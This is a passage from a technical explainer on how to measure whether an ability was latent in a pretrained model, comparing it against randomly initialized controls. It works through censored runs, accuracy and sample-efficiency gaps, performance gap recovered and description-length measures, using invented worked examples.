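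Training accuracy helps to decide whether more steps are worthwhile. If it is nearly perfect while validation accuracy is close to chance, the network may be in the long delay that Power and colleagues described. The rule would stop it too soon, so it should run to the upper limit. If training accuracy has leveled off at a low value, more steps are unlikely to help. The frozen random network got 62.9% on its CIFAR-10 training images and 61.1% on test images, so it couldn't fit even the examples it had seen. The same random network reached 96.4% on the training images when every weight was trainable, which shows that the limit came from freezing most of the weights and not from the data. A plateau shouldn't be declared too quickly, though, because Tan and colleagues found that adapters were still storing more after 16,000 steps.

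### Runs that never reach the target

To compare training speed, the researcher needs the same target score for both arms, because otherwise a network that stops improving early at a poor score can look fast. Lu and colleagues instead counted the steps until each network stopped improving, using the same learning rate for both. By that measure, pretraining made no difference to speed on CIFAR-10, even though the random network leveled off 6.5 points lower.

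Rothermel and colleagues used the frozen pretrained network's best accuracy as the target. The frozen random network never reached it on any task. These are censored results, because the number of steps it would have needed is known only to exceed the limit:

| Task | Frozen pretrained | Frozen random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 190,000 | More than 300,000 | More than 1.5 |
| MNIST | 240,000 | More than 400,000 | More than 1.6 |
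| CIFAR-10 | 380,000 | More than 400,000 | More than 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10-LRA | 240,000 | More than 300,000 | More than 1.25 |

The true ratios could be 2, 100 or infinite. Treating the limit as the time the random network needs would make pretraining seem to save very little, but the runs don't establish that the random network is incapable either. The bounds are weak because the limits were close to the time the pretrained network needed. If the random network still failed with a limit ten times as long as the pretrained network needed, the ratio would have to be more than 10.

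The researcher should also avoid dropping censored runs from an average. Suppose three seeds reach the target after 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 steps, and two others have not reached it after 100,000. The average of the three successes is 50,000, which leaves out the two slowest runs. The median of all five is 60,000, however long the other two would have taken. If three of the five had failed, the researcher should report the median as "more than 100,000".

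Each censored entry should include the step limit, the best score, the learning rates tried, and whether the score was still rising when training stopped. If it was still rising, a longer run might reach the target. If it had been flat for most of the run at every learning rate, the researcher can reasonably suspect that this adapter can't reach the target on this base. If every run diverged, the researcher hasn't yet found a usable learning rate, and the result is no evidence about whether this adapter can reach the target on this base.

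## What do accuracy gaps and sample-efficiency gaps say about what was latent?

After training both arms fairly, the researcher has to turn the scores into a measure of what pretraining contributed. They can fix the number of training examples and compare accuracies, or fix a target accuracy and compare how many examples each arm needs to reach it. These two comparisons can give very different impressions of the same experiment.

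Take an invented yes/no task in which half of the correct answers are "yes". The researcher trains the same adapter on both bases with increasing amounts of data and gets these test accuracies:

| Training examples | Pretrained base | Random base | Accuracy gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 80% | 51% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 60% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 88% | 2 |

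If a_P(n) and a_R(n) are the accuracies of the pretrained and random arms after n examples, the accuracy gap is

G(n) = a_P(n) − a_R(n)

For a target accuracy t, let n_P(t) and n_R(t) be the smallest numbers of examples with which each arm reaches t. The sample-efficiency gap is the ratio

S(t) = n_R(t) / n_P(t)

| Target | Pretrained base | Random base | Sample-efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
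| 80% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 88% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 10,000 | More than 100,000 | More than 10 |

The random base needs 100 times as much data as the pretrained base to reach either 80% or 88% accuracy. A researcher who compared accuracy at only one dataset size would miss this, concluding from 100 examples that the task is nearly impossible without pretraining, or from 100,000 that pretraining hardly matters. At the 90% target, the random base's result is censored, so the true ratio could still be 100, or the random base might never reach 90%.

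The accuracy gap shrinks with more data in real experiments too. In *Selfie* (2019), pretraining an image network on unlabeled pictures added 1.4 points of accuracy when fine-tuning used 20% of ImageNet's labels and 0.1 points when it used all of them.

### What distorts an accuracy gap

The guessing rate changes the size of the gap even when the models know exactly the same things. Suppose that a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, and that a guess is right with probability g. Its accuracy is

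a = k + (1 − k)g

If the pretrained arm knows 60% of the answers and the random arm knows 20%, the results depend on the type of question:

| Question type | Pretrained arm | Random arm | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Four options | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Open answer, no lucky guesses | 60% | 20% | 40 |

Solving the formula for k gives a corrected score of (a − g)/(1 − g), which restores the 40-point gap in all three rows. In the first example, this correction doubles every gap.

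No such formula corrects for a ceiling on accuracy. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a model that has fully mastered the task scores about 90%, and the gap between the pretrained and random arms closes as the random arm approaches that score. On the four algorithmic tasks where Zhong and Andreas got 100% from random transformers, a pretrained model could not have scored higher, so the gap in final accuracy would have been zero or negative, however much less data the pretrained model had needed.

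Scoring by exact match can widen or narrow the gap between two models. Suppose that answers are ten tokens long and errors are independent. A model that gets 95% of tokens right gets 60% of answers right, and one that gets 80% of tokens right gets 11%, so a 15-point gap per token becomes a 49-point gap per answer. But if the two models get 80% and 50% of tokens right, they score 11% and 0.1%, and a 30-point gap becomes an 11-point one. Accuracy on yes/no questions also misses improvement below 50%. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 45%, its accuracy doesn't change. Reporting the average log probability of the correct answer alongside accuracy shows this progress.

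Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy by teaching the model the answer format. A pretrained model might classify every case correctly but write "I would say so" where the scorer expects "yes". It would score zero before fine-tuning and could improve enormously after a few dozen examples without getting any better at the task. Donoway and colleagues treat format learning as a brief early phase, distinct from acquiring the ability. Researchers can remove most of this effect by comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of scoring the text it writes.

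The meaning of the answer words can also give the pretrained arm an advantage. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compared fine-tuning a pretrained RoBERTa with a written prompt to fine-tuning it with a new classification head. To measure the effect of the answer words, it replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On CB, a small set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt saved 90 training examples with the ordinary words and 12 with the names. On MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind, it saved about 3,500 with the words and 3,400 with the names. The words therefore matter most when there is little data, which is also where accuracy gaps tend to be largest. Using arbitrary answer words in both arms would remove this advantage.

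### Performance gap recovered

Some researchers express a gain as a share of the largest possible gain. The best-known measure of this kind comes from weak-to-strong experiments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the strong model trained on weak labels, called the student, with its supervisor and with a "ceiling", the same strong model fine-tuned on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

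PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 50%. The guessing correction cancels out of this fraction, which is an advantage over the accuracy gap. Newer work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the PGR.

PGR can change a great deal while the strong model's latent ability stays the same, so a PGR of 50% doesn't show that the weak labels elicited half of that ability, even though Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". On 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, they raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% by adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions. Stopping each run at its most accurate step, as judged by the correct labels,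 added 15 points compared with training to the end. With unlimited weak labels and ordinary training, they expect the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would make the PGR zero. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise attributes the main limits on the student to the weak model and the training objective.

Both ends of the scale also cause problems. The bottom is the supervisor's score, and the student may have started above it. In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Suppose a student scores 40% before training and 30% after, its supervisor scores 20%, and the ceiling is 60%. The PGR is 25%, even though training on the weak labels lowered the student's score by 10 points.

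Fine-tuning on correct labels, which sets the ceiling for performance gap recovered (PGR), can teach new abilities as well as elicit latent ones. A randomly initialized network could therefore have a positive PGR. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of examples correctly and makes its errors at random. With enough of these labels, a randomly initialized network might average out the errors and reach 80% accuracy. If the same network reaches 88% with correct labels, its PGR is 56% without any pretraining.

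PGR is useful for comparing training methods on the same models and labels, which is mostly how Burns and colleagues use it. It doesn't measure how much of an ability was latent. The same goes for a similar share that researchers might calculate from a random-initialization control, the random arm's gain over guessing divided by the pretrained arm's gain:

| Training examples | Random arm's share of the gain | Remainder |
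|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 5% |

The pretrained base was identical in every row, yet calling the remainder "the latent share" would imply that 97% of the ability was latent in the first row and 5% in the last.

### Measuring pretraining in training examples

Measuring the benefit of pretraining in training examples instead of accuracy avoids some of these problems. If both arms take the same test, correcting for guessing changes the target score but not the number of examples each arm needs to reach it. Several groups developed measures of this kind around 2020.

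Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, defined the utility of pretraining with n labels as

U(n) = n̂/n − 1

where n̂ is the number of labels with which a randomly initialized network matches the pretrained one. In the invented example, U(100) = 10,000/100 − 1 = 99. Newell and Deng pretrained image networks on computer-generated pictures of objects and found that utility was high with few labels but fell toward zero with many. It usually got there before accuracy had stopped improving. They infer that pretraining mainly reduced overfitting, since a network that was simply easier to optimize should have kept its advantage with plentiful data.

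The size of the largest random run limits the utility that an experiment can measure. If that run uses 100,000 labels, the ratio cannot exceed 2 at n = 50,000 or 10 at n = 10,000. Dropping the censored points would therefore make the benefit of pretraining appear to fall with more data even if it were constant. Newell and Deng shaded the unmeasurable regions gray in their plots.

They also fine-tuned every weight, and their results with frozen networks were quite different. On their hardest images, a linear classifier on frozen features scored 74.5% after one kind of pretraining and 32.9% after another, which was predicting how far an image had been rotated. Yet when the whole network was trainable, the rotation method saved more labels than the other one. A sample-efficiency gap from full fine-tuning is therefore no substitute for one measured with the adapter.

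Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained transformers on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with transformers trained only on Python. They called the extra Python that the second group would have needed to catch up the effective data transferred, D_T. When data was scarce, it followed the formula

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of non-embedding parameters. The estimates were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the reported D_T was about 1,000 times D_F. The formula gives about 475 times, so it is only a rough guide for a single model.

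The ratio of data needed is (D_F + D_T)/D_F, and α determines how it changes. If α is 0, pretraining is worth a fixed number of extra examples. If α is 1, it multiplies whatever data the researcher has. Suppose that pretraining is worth 9,900 extra examples at n = 100, as in the invented task. The ratios would then be:

| α | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11 | 2 |
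| 0.18 | 100 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The invented example, with its constant ratio of 100, matches the last row. Hernandez and colleagues' Python results were much closer to the first row. A ratio measured with 100 examples may therefore be a poor estimate of the ratio with 10,000.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether their models' performance on Python came from Python already in the English pretraining text rather than from transfer. Before fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if Python had made up 0.3% of their pretraining data. The team then added 0.3% Python to that data, which should have doubled the effective amount of Python if hidden Python explained the original performance. The effective amount rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the original effect probably came from the English. Few studies of latent abilities check the pretraining data this directly.

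Pretraining hurt the smallest models when there was a lot of fine-tuning data, and they never caught up with those trained from scratch. The sample-efficiency gap can therefore be less than 1. Hernandez and colleagues did not investigate whether better tuning would have fixed this.

A later formula implies a different pattern. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model after p tokens of pretraining and f examples' worth of fine-tuning data with

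L = (A·p^−a + G)·f^−b + E

Here G is the part of the transfer problem that no amount of pretraining removes, and E is the lowest loss that any model could reach. Let c₁ and c₂ be the values of the bracket for two models, the first with less pretraining. They reach the same loss when

f₁/f₂ = (c₁/c₂)^(1/b)

The target loss doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the ratio is the same for every target, as in the row where α is 1. But the formula can't describe an untrained network, because its first term becomes infinite when p is zero. Other formulas might also fit better, according to the paper. Assuming either a constant or a falling ratio would be unwise without measurements at several dataset sizes.

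Le Scao and Rush averaged over targets instead of choosing one. They took the range of accuracies that both methods reached, from t₁ to t₂, and calculated the average number of examples saved:

average advantage = 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ [n_head(t) − n_prompt(t)] dt

On MNLI, the prompt was worth 3,506 ± 536 examples. Both methods started from the same pretrained model, so this figure measures the benefit of the prompt, not of pretraining. The same formula would work for a random-initialization control.

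It averages differences rather than ratios, so the accuracy targets that need the most examples dominate. With linear interpolation between the points of the invented example, the pretrained base saves an average of about 5,400 examples between 60% and 80% accuracy, and about 54,000 between 80% and 88%. The top 8 points therefore account for 80% of the total savings. Averaging the logarithm of S(t) would give more weight to targets that need fewer examples. The average also depends on how the researcher spaces the accuracy scale, unlike the ratio at a single target. When Le Scao and Rush gave more weight to gains near the top, the advantage of prompting rose on two tasks and fell on two others.

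### Choosing the target and tuning at every size

Small errors in accuracy can cause large errors in the ratio where a learning curve is nearly flat. In the invented example, the pretrained base goes from 88% to 90% as its data increases tenfold, so on a logarithmic scale each point of accuracy corresponds to a factor of 3.2 in examples. The random base's curve is steep between 60% and 80%, and a point there corresponds to a factor of only 1.12. Hernandez and colleagues had the same problem with large datasets, where their curves nearly overlapped and small variations in performance could change the estimate substantially.

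Very low targets are unreliable for another reason. The pretrained base passes 60% somewhere between 0 and 100 examples, so S(60%) is at least 10, but finding out whether it is 15 or 150 would require smaller training sets. Good targets are well above guessing, below the point where either curve flattens, and fixed before the researcher sees the random arm's results. Reporting at least two targets helps. Accuracy can dip as data increases, so Le Scao and Rush plotted the best score achieved with each amount of data or less, which prevents a curve from crossing the target several times.

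Both arms need a separate search over learning rates and training lengths at each dataset size. Suppose the researcher tunes the random arm only on the full 100,000 examples, and those settings lower its accuracy at 10,000 examples from 80% to 75%. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale would then suggest that the random arm needs about 24,000 examples to reach 80%, and the ratio would rise from 100 to 240. Hernandez and colleagues list a similar problem among their limitations. They did not tune for small datasets, and on the smallest ones training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise.

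Small training sets also need many passes. With a batch size of 20, one pass over 100 examples takes only five steps. Le Scao and Rush always trained for at least 250 steps, which could mean more than 100 passes over a smaller set.

Tuning also uses labels. If the researcher chooses the settings with 1,000 validation examples, the pretrained arm has used 1,100 labels rather than 100 to reach 80%, and the random arm has used 11,000 rather than 10,000. Counting the validation labels reduces the ratio from 100 to 10. They matter for estimating how much data a person would need to bring out the ability, but a comparison of how much each base learns from its training set can leave them out. In either case, a paper should at least report how many validation labels it used.

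When there are few training examples, the choice of examples adds noise. On COPA, a small test of everyday cause and effect, Le Scao and Rush estimated that prompting was worth 288 extra examples, with an uncertainty of 242, even though they ran each setting four times. Using the same subsets of examples in both arms removes some of this noise, and repeating the comparison with several subsets shows how much remains.

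### Quick learning and latent ability

The accuracy gap is most useful when the amount of data is fixed by circumstance. An evaluator who wants to know what someone could do with 100 examples can look at the 100-example row, even if the random arm never reaches any interesting target. The conclusion from any single gap depends on the choice of n, so the researcher should give the gap at every size tested. If the gap stays open after both curves have flattened, more data of the same kind would not replace pretraining, at least with that adapter and that training method.

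Donoway and colleagues include sample complexity, the amount of data needed to learn a task, among the measures that do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching. The sample-efficiency gap seems closer to the idea of latency, since a model that already has an ability should need only a few examples to start using it, but pretraining can also reduce the data needed to learn something new. Suppose a researcher makes up a rule that labels a restaurant review "yes" if it mentions the price before the food. No model has this rule before training. But a pretrained model already recognizes words for prices and dishes, so it might learn the rule from 100 reviews, while a random base needs 10,000 to work out which words matter. The ratio would be 100, and it might also be 100 for a task that the pretrained model could already do. Pretraining can even help a network learn meaningless labels, such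 as Li, Cotterell and Sachan's random word tags.

One defense of the ratio is that the pretrained arm's own count, n_P(t), limits how much the model can have learned from the labels. A hundred yes/no labels carry at most 100 bits, so if the model goes on to answer thousands of varied questions that no short rule covers, most of what it uses must have come from somewhere else. This is a good argument for hard tasks, but the made-up restaurant rule also fits into 100 bits, so the model could have learned it from the labels. The argument depends on the absolute count too, which the ratio doesn't show. Needing 1 million examples instead of 100 million still gives a ratio of 100, and nobody would describe training on a million examples as merely bringing out an ability.

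A low ratio doesn't rule out a latent ability either. If a task is so simple that a random base learns it from 50 examples, a pretrained model that needs 10 has a ratio of only 5, even if it had the ability from the start. It makes sense to report n_P(t) and n_R(t) alongside their ratio. For someone assessing a dangerous capability, n_P(t) may be the most important of the three, because an ability that 100 examples can produce is a concern whether they elicited it or taught it.

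## What do whole learning curves add?

Accuracy gaps and sample-efficiency gaps use one or two points on each learning curve. Other measures sum the loss along the whole curve, in bits, and can be used to estimate how much information a base had to take from the labels before it performed well. A low estimate can mislead, because a base that learns nothing also takes no information from the labels.

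### Coding labels one at a time

Suppose Alice has 1,000 film reviews, each labeled "yes" or "no", and Bob has the same reviews without the labels. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and both have the same model. If the model gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send it. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.32 bits when it is 80% and 2.32 bits when it is 20%.

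In prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"), they repeat three steps for each review:

1. Both run their copy of the model on the review to get its probabilities.
2. Alice encodes the correct label using those probabilities, and Bob decodes it.
3. Both train their copies on the review and its label, with the same settings.

The copies stay identical, so Alice never has to send any weights. If the model gives the first four labels probabilities of 50%, 50%, 70% and 90%, they take 1 + 1 + 0.51 + 0.15 bits, or about 2.7 in total. Without a model they would take 4. The prequential code length of a dataset is the sum

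Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss in bits on label yᵢ for input xᵢ, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights just before the model trains on that example. Memorizing a label afterward doesn't make it any cheaper. Alice and Bob can also train on the same labels for more epochs without sending anything else, so only the first pass counts.

The sum is the area under the learning curve, and part of that area has nothing to do with learning. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model needs about 0.47 bits per label, so the total grows with every label sent. A measure of learning has to subtract the bits due to this label noise.

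### Two ways to subtract the remainder

Whitney, Song and colleagues introduced surplus description length (SDL) in *Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors* (2021). Donoway and colleagues define it as

SDL = prequential code length − n·L*

where n is the number of labels and L* is the lowest expected loss that any model of the same kind could reach. In an appendix, they describe SDL differently, as the information needed to train a model to a chosen loss ε. The choice between a loss fixed in advance and a loss that depends on the run turns out to matter a great deal.

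L* is usually unknown. Excess description length (EDL) replaces it with the test loss of the final trained model:

EDL = prequential code length − n·L_test

Since L_test can't be below L* in expectation, EDL is at most as large as SDL. The two are equal when training finds the best possible model.

The invented yes/no task from the accuracy comparison shows how this works. Suppose that each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model that is right 80% of the time gives its answers a probability of 80%. Its average loss is then 0.72 bits. The held-out losses are:

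| Training examples | Pretrained base | Random base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

With only five measurements per curve, the simplest estimate divides the labels into blocks and counts every label in a block at the loss measured when the block began. For the pretrained base, the first 1,000 labels take

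100 × 1.00 + 900 × 0.72 = 748 bits

The final model would need 1,000 × 0.53 = 530 bits for 1,000 new labels, so the EDL is 748 − 530 = 218 bits. For the random base, the same calculation gives 1,000 − 970 = 30 bits.

The random base has a low EDL because it has learned almost nothing. Its accuracy is only 60%, and subtracting its poor test loss removes nearly the whole code length. A researcher who expects elicitation to take fewer bits than teaching might misread the low EDL as evidence that the random base already had the ability.

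### Comparing at the same loss

The order reverses when both bases have to reach the same loss:

| Loss reached | EDL, pretrained base | EDL, random base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 28 bits | 2,530 bits |
| 0.53 | 218 bits | 21,530 bits |

A low EDL therefore means little until the researcher fixes the loss that the model has to reach.

Coarse blocks exaggerate these figures because the loss falls within each block. Counting every label at the loss measured at the end of its block gives an underestimate. Even then, the random base needs 253 bits to reach 0.72 and 2,153 to reach 0.53, far above the pretrained base's highest estimates of 28 and 218. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the blocks, provided the loss never rises.

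SDL avoids the original problem because it subtracts the same amount from both arms. If L* is 0.47, the SDL at 1,000 examples is 278 bits for the pretrained base and 530 for the random one. The difference of 252 bits equals the difference between their code lengths, 748 and 1,000. A researcher who doesn't know L* can therefore compare the code lengths at the same number of examples.

At equal loss, the random base's EDL is 90 to 99 times as large as the pretrained base's, which is close to the sample-efficiency gap of 100. The two ratios are close because stretching a learning curve horizontally by a factor of c also multiplies its EDL at any given loss by c. When two curves differ only by such a stretch, comparing the whole curves adds no information beyond the sample-efficiency gap.

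The whole curve adds more when the curves have different shapes. Suppose two bases both reach a loss of 0.53 bits after 1,000 examples. One gets within 0.05 bits of that after 50 examples, and the other stays at 1.00 for the first 900. The sample-efficiency gap is 1, but the first base's EDL is at most 71 bits and the second's is at least 423.

The whole curve can also give more information about a censored result. The random base never reaches a loss of 0.47, which corresponds to 90% accuracy, so we know only that its sample-efficiency gap at that target is more than 10. By 100,000 examples, encoding its labels has taken 27,530 bits more than it would have at a loss of 0.47. The pretrained base took 818 extra bits before it reached that loss. The ratio of extra bits is at least 34 by this block estimate, which uses how far the random base was from the target as well as the fact that it missed.

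Two bases with the same loss may still have learned different rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as if it chose the rule p with the lowest total cost,

L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, D(p) is the number of bits the rule wastes on each label, and N is the number of labels. With few labels, a crude shortcut wins because it is short. With many labels, a more accurate rule makes up for its length.

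They note that L(p) depends on the learner, whose prior knowledge can make some rules shorter. Suppose that a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while the full rule wastes no bits but takes 5,000 to describe on a random base. The random base should switch to the full rule after 4,950/0.3 = 16,500 labels. If pretraining cuts the full rule to 200 bits, the pretrained base should switch after 150/0.3 = 500 labels. Between 500 and 16,500 labels, the pretrained base would rely on the full rule and the random base on the shortcut.

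Marty and colleagues report that, on an image task with handwritten digits and misleading color cues, neural networks switched between features as this theory predicts. They did not compare pretrained and random bases, but it still makes sense to match the two arms on test examples where the obvious shortcut fails, as well as on the ordinary test set.

### Signatures of elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues also claim that elicitation and teaching look different as the dataset grows. In elicitation, the EDL per example falls steadily because each new example adds less than the one before. In teaching, it rises at first, while the model is still assembling the parts of the ability. The ratio of total EDL to improvement is small in elicitation and large in teaching.

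The EDL per example is the average loss so far minus the final loss. In the invented task it follows both patterns:

| Training examples | Pretrained base | Random base |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

To explain the rise, they use a toy model in which a task consists of K separate concepts and the learner has to see an example of each. Early examples mostly cover new concepts, and each makes later examples slightly easier to predict. The EDL per example peaks after about 1.79 × K examples, when the learner has seen 83% of the concepts, and then falls as the examples become redundant.

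This toy model also shows a weakness in the signature. EDL per example peaks at about 1,790 examples for a base with 1,000 concepts to learn, but at about 36 for a base with only 20. An experiment whose smallest dataset has 100 examples would therefore find a steady fall for the second base, even though both bases are learning something new and follow the same curve on different scales. A falling EDL per example may show only that most of the learning took place within the smallest dataset. Starting with a handful of examples would help rule this out.

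The brief early phase of format learning can cause a similar confusion. In a teaching task, it may make the EDL per example fall before rising, so an experiment that stops too early would record only the fall.

The evidence for the signatures comes from pretrained models. Donoway and colleagues list models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and one named after TinyStories, which they tested on arithmetic and reasoning. In one experiment, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication made a later task look like elicitation and reduced the information that task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers knew which skill they had added.

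*Bits That Count* reports similar findings for reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. This comparison is made at a fixed performance level, so it avoids the trap in the invented task. Neither work lists a randomly initialized network among its models, so it is still unclear how reliably such a network would show the teaching signature.

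Even a very small EDL at a good loss doesn't prove that the ability was latent. Donoway and colleagues suggest that examples can elicit an ability by showing the model which of its existing skills to use. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 equally likely skills. But the pretrained base's EDL at a loss of 0.72 is 28 bits, which is enough to pick one of about 268 million rules. Some of those rules could be new to the model, like the made-up rule about restaurant reviews.

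### Getting EDL from a training run

A training run already produces almost everything that EDL requires:

- the loss on each batch before the model trains on it, for the first epoch only
- the number of labels or answer tokens in each batch
- the test loss of the final checkpoint, on data from the same distribution

Training software often records the average loss per token in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. To get the total in bits, the researcher multiplies each average by the number of tokens it covers, adds up the results and divides by ln 2. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes predictions worse, so the researcher should measure these losses with dropout turned off.

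Batch size matters too, because the untrained adapter codes the whole first batch, whether that is 10 labels or 100. Both arms should use the same batch size and order of examples. Repeating the runs with several orders shows how much the order matters.

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the base and the data. Suppose the pretrained base trains at a lower learning rate, so its first 1,000 labels take 900 bits instead of 748. After more epochs, it reaches the same test loss of 0.53. Its EDL is up 70%, to 370 bits, although the base, the labels and the final performance are the same. An unsuitable learning rate in the random arm could likewise make pretraining seem to save more bits than it does.

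Donoway and colleagues advise holding the algorithm fixed when comparing models. For this control, holding the search procedure fixed and letting each arm use its own best settings is better, because copying one learning rate to both arms would bring back unequal tuning. Telling Bob which of 27 settings to use takes less than 5 bits, which is noticeable when added to an EDL of 28 bits but trivial when added to one of 2,530.

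Researchers can also train a separate model at each dataset size, as in the invented task, and use the held-out losses to estimate the code length in blocks. They can then tune every run and train it for as many epochs as it needs, so a slow start distorts the estimate less. This takes more compute, and the blocks have to be small where the loss falls quickly.

EDL can be noisy because it is a small difference between two large numbers. In the invented task, the pretrained base's loss on a single test label has a standard deviation of about 0.95 bits, even at its best. With 10,000 test labels, the uncertainty in the average loss is about 0.0095 bits. Multiplying by the 100,000 training labels gives an uncertainty of about 950 bits, which is larger than the 818-bit EDL the researcher is trying to measure.

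EDL can also be negative. If the random arm trains too long on 1,000 labels and becomes confidently wrong, its test loss might rise to 1.20, which would make its EDL 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 bits. This is another reason to use the best validation checkpoint.

### Score only the answer

Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer tokens, because the loss on the rest of the output mostly measures how well the model has learned the format. This matters even more with a random base, whose loss starts at about 17 bits per token with a vocabulary of 128,000. If the output is "The answer is yes", the three words before the answer would take about 51 bits in the first example, compared with 1 bit for an ordinary yes/no decision.

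The answer token would also start at 17 bits, since the random base gives "yes" and "no" about the same probability as any other token. Rescaling the probabilities of those two tokens to add up to 1 fixes this. Both arms then start at about 1 bit, unless the pretrained base already favors one answer.

For math problems with written solutions, computing the loss on only the final number can fail to measure the ability in question. During supervised training, the model predicts that number after reading the correct solution, which usually makes it obvious. A low loss may then show only that the model can copy a result from the previous line. Training both arms to give the number directly avoids this, but it tests a harder skill than solving the problem in steps.

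### Counting the whole program

EDL doesn't count the inputs, because Bob already has the reviews. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' task complexity, C(T_δ), counts the whole program, including the inputs if the program trains on examples. A hundred reviews of 200 tokens each would take 80,000 bits at 4 bits per token, while their yes/no labels would take at most 100 bits. An EDL of 28 bits is therefore not the length of a program that does the task.

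They estimated C(T_δ | θ), the complexity when the program can use a model's weights, by building three kinds of program. One contains compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, another contains an adapter's weights, and the third contains a compressed prompt. In general, prompts did best among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest. An argument based on adapter size alone may therefore overstate how much information a task needs.

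Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, none of the three pretrained models initially scored above 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which was the Python script itself, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

For Olmo3-7B, one of the two models that they also tested with random weights, the best scores from any program were:

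| Task | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.1% | 67.6% |
| IFEval | 26.6% | 68.5% |

IFEval tests whether a model follows rules that a computer can check, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas. Even meaningless text can lack commas, so the random model's 26.6% probably doesn't show an ability to follow a quarter of its instructions. On both tasks, the random model may have scored at or near the floor.

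The random model's learning rates may also have been unsuitable. The listed rates are 0.0001 and 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00001 and 0.000001 for training the full model, with no separate search for random weights. Researchers often train language models from scratch at around 0.0003, 30 times the higher full-model rate. Better tuning might raise the random scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to close a 66-point gap on GSM8K, because the network would have to learn English and arithmetic from 395,000 worked problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues were mainly interested in how pretraining and post-training change the length of program needed, and they describe the random model's poor results as expected.

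Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, changed program length more than it changed the best score. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million for IFEval. After post-training, going beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores. Some of this effect may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both benchmarks. Unlike a single accuracy gap, the comparison still separates whether a model can reach a given score from how much information it needs to get there.

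### Why the difference is out of reach

The information that a model contains about a task is C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ). Subtracting the length of the shortest program found with the pretrained weights from the length of the shortest one found without them can overestimate or underestimate this quantity, because each length is only an upper bound on the corresponding term.

Suppose the true complexity of a task is 1,000,000 bits without the model and 1,000 bits with it. The model then contains 999,000 bits of information about the task.

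| Shortest program found without the model | Shortest program found with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 4,999,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 |

In the top row, a poor search without the model makes the model seem to contain five times as much information as it does. An undertrained random arm would cause this error. In the bottom row, a poor search with the model hides most of the information.

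Showing that a model contains at least a given amount of information requires a lower bound on C(T_δ), which means proving that no shorter program could do the task without the model. No number of failed training runs can prove that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the difference between the task's complexity with and without the model, and base their formal version of the hypothesis only on the complexity with the model.

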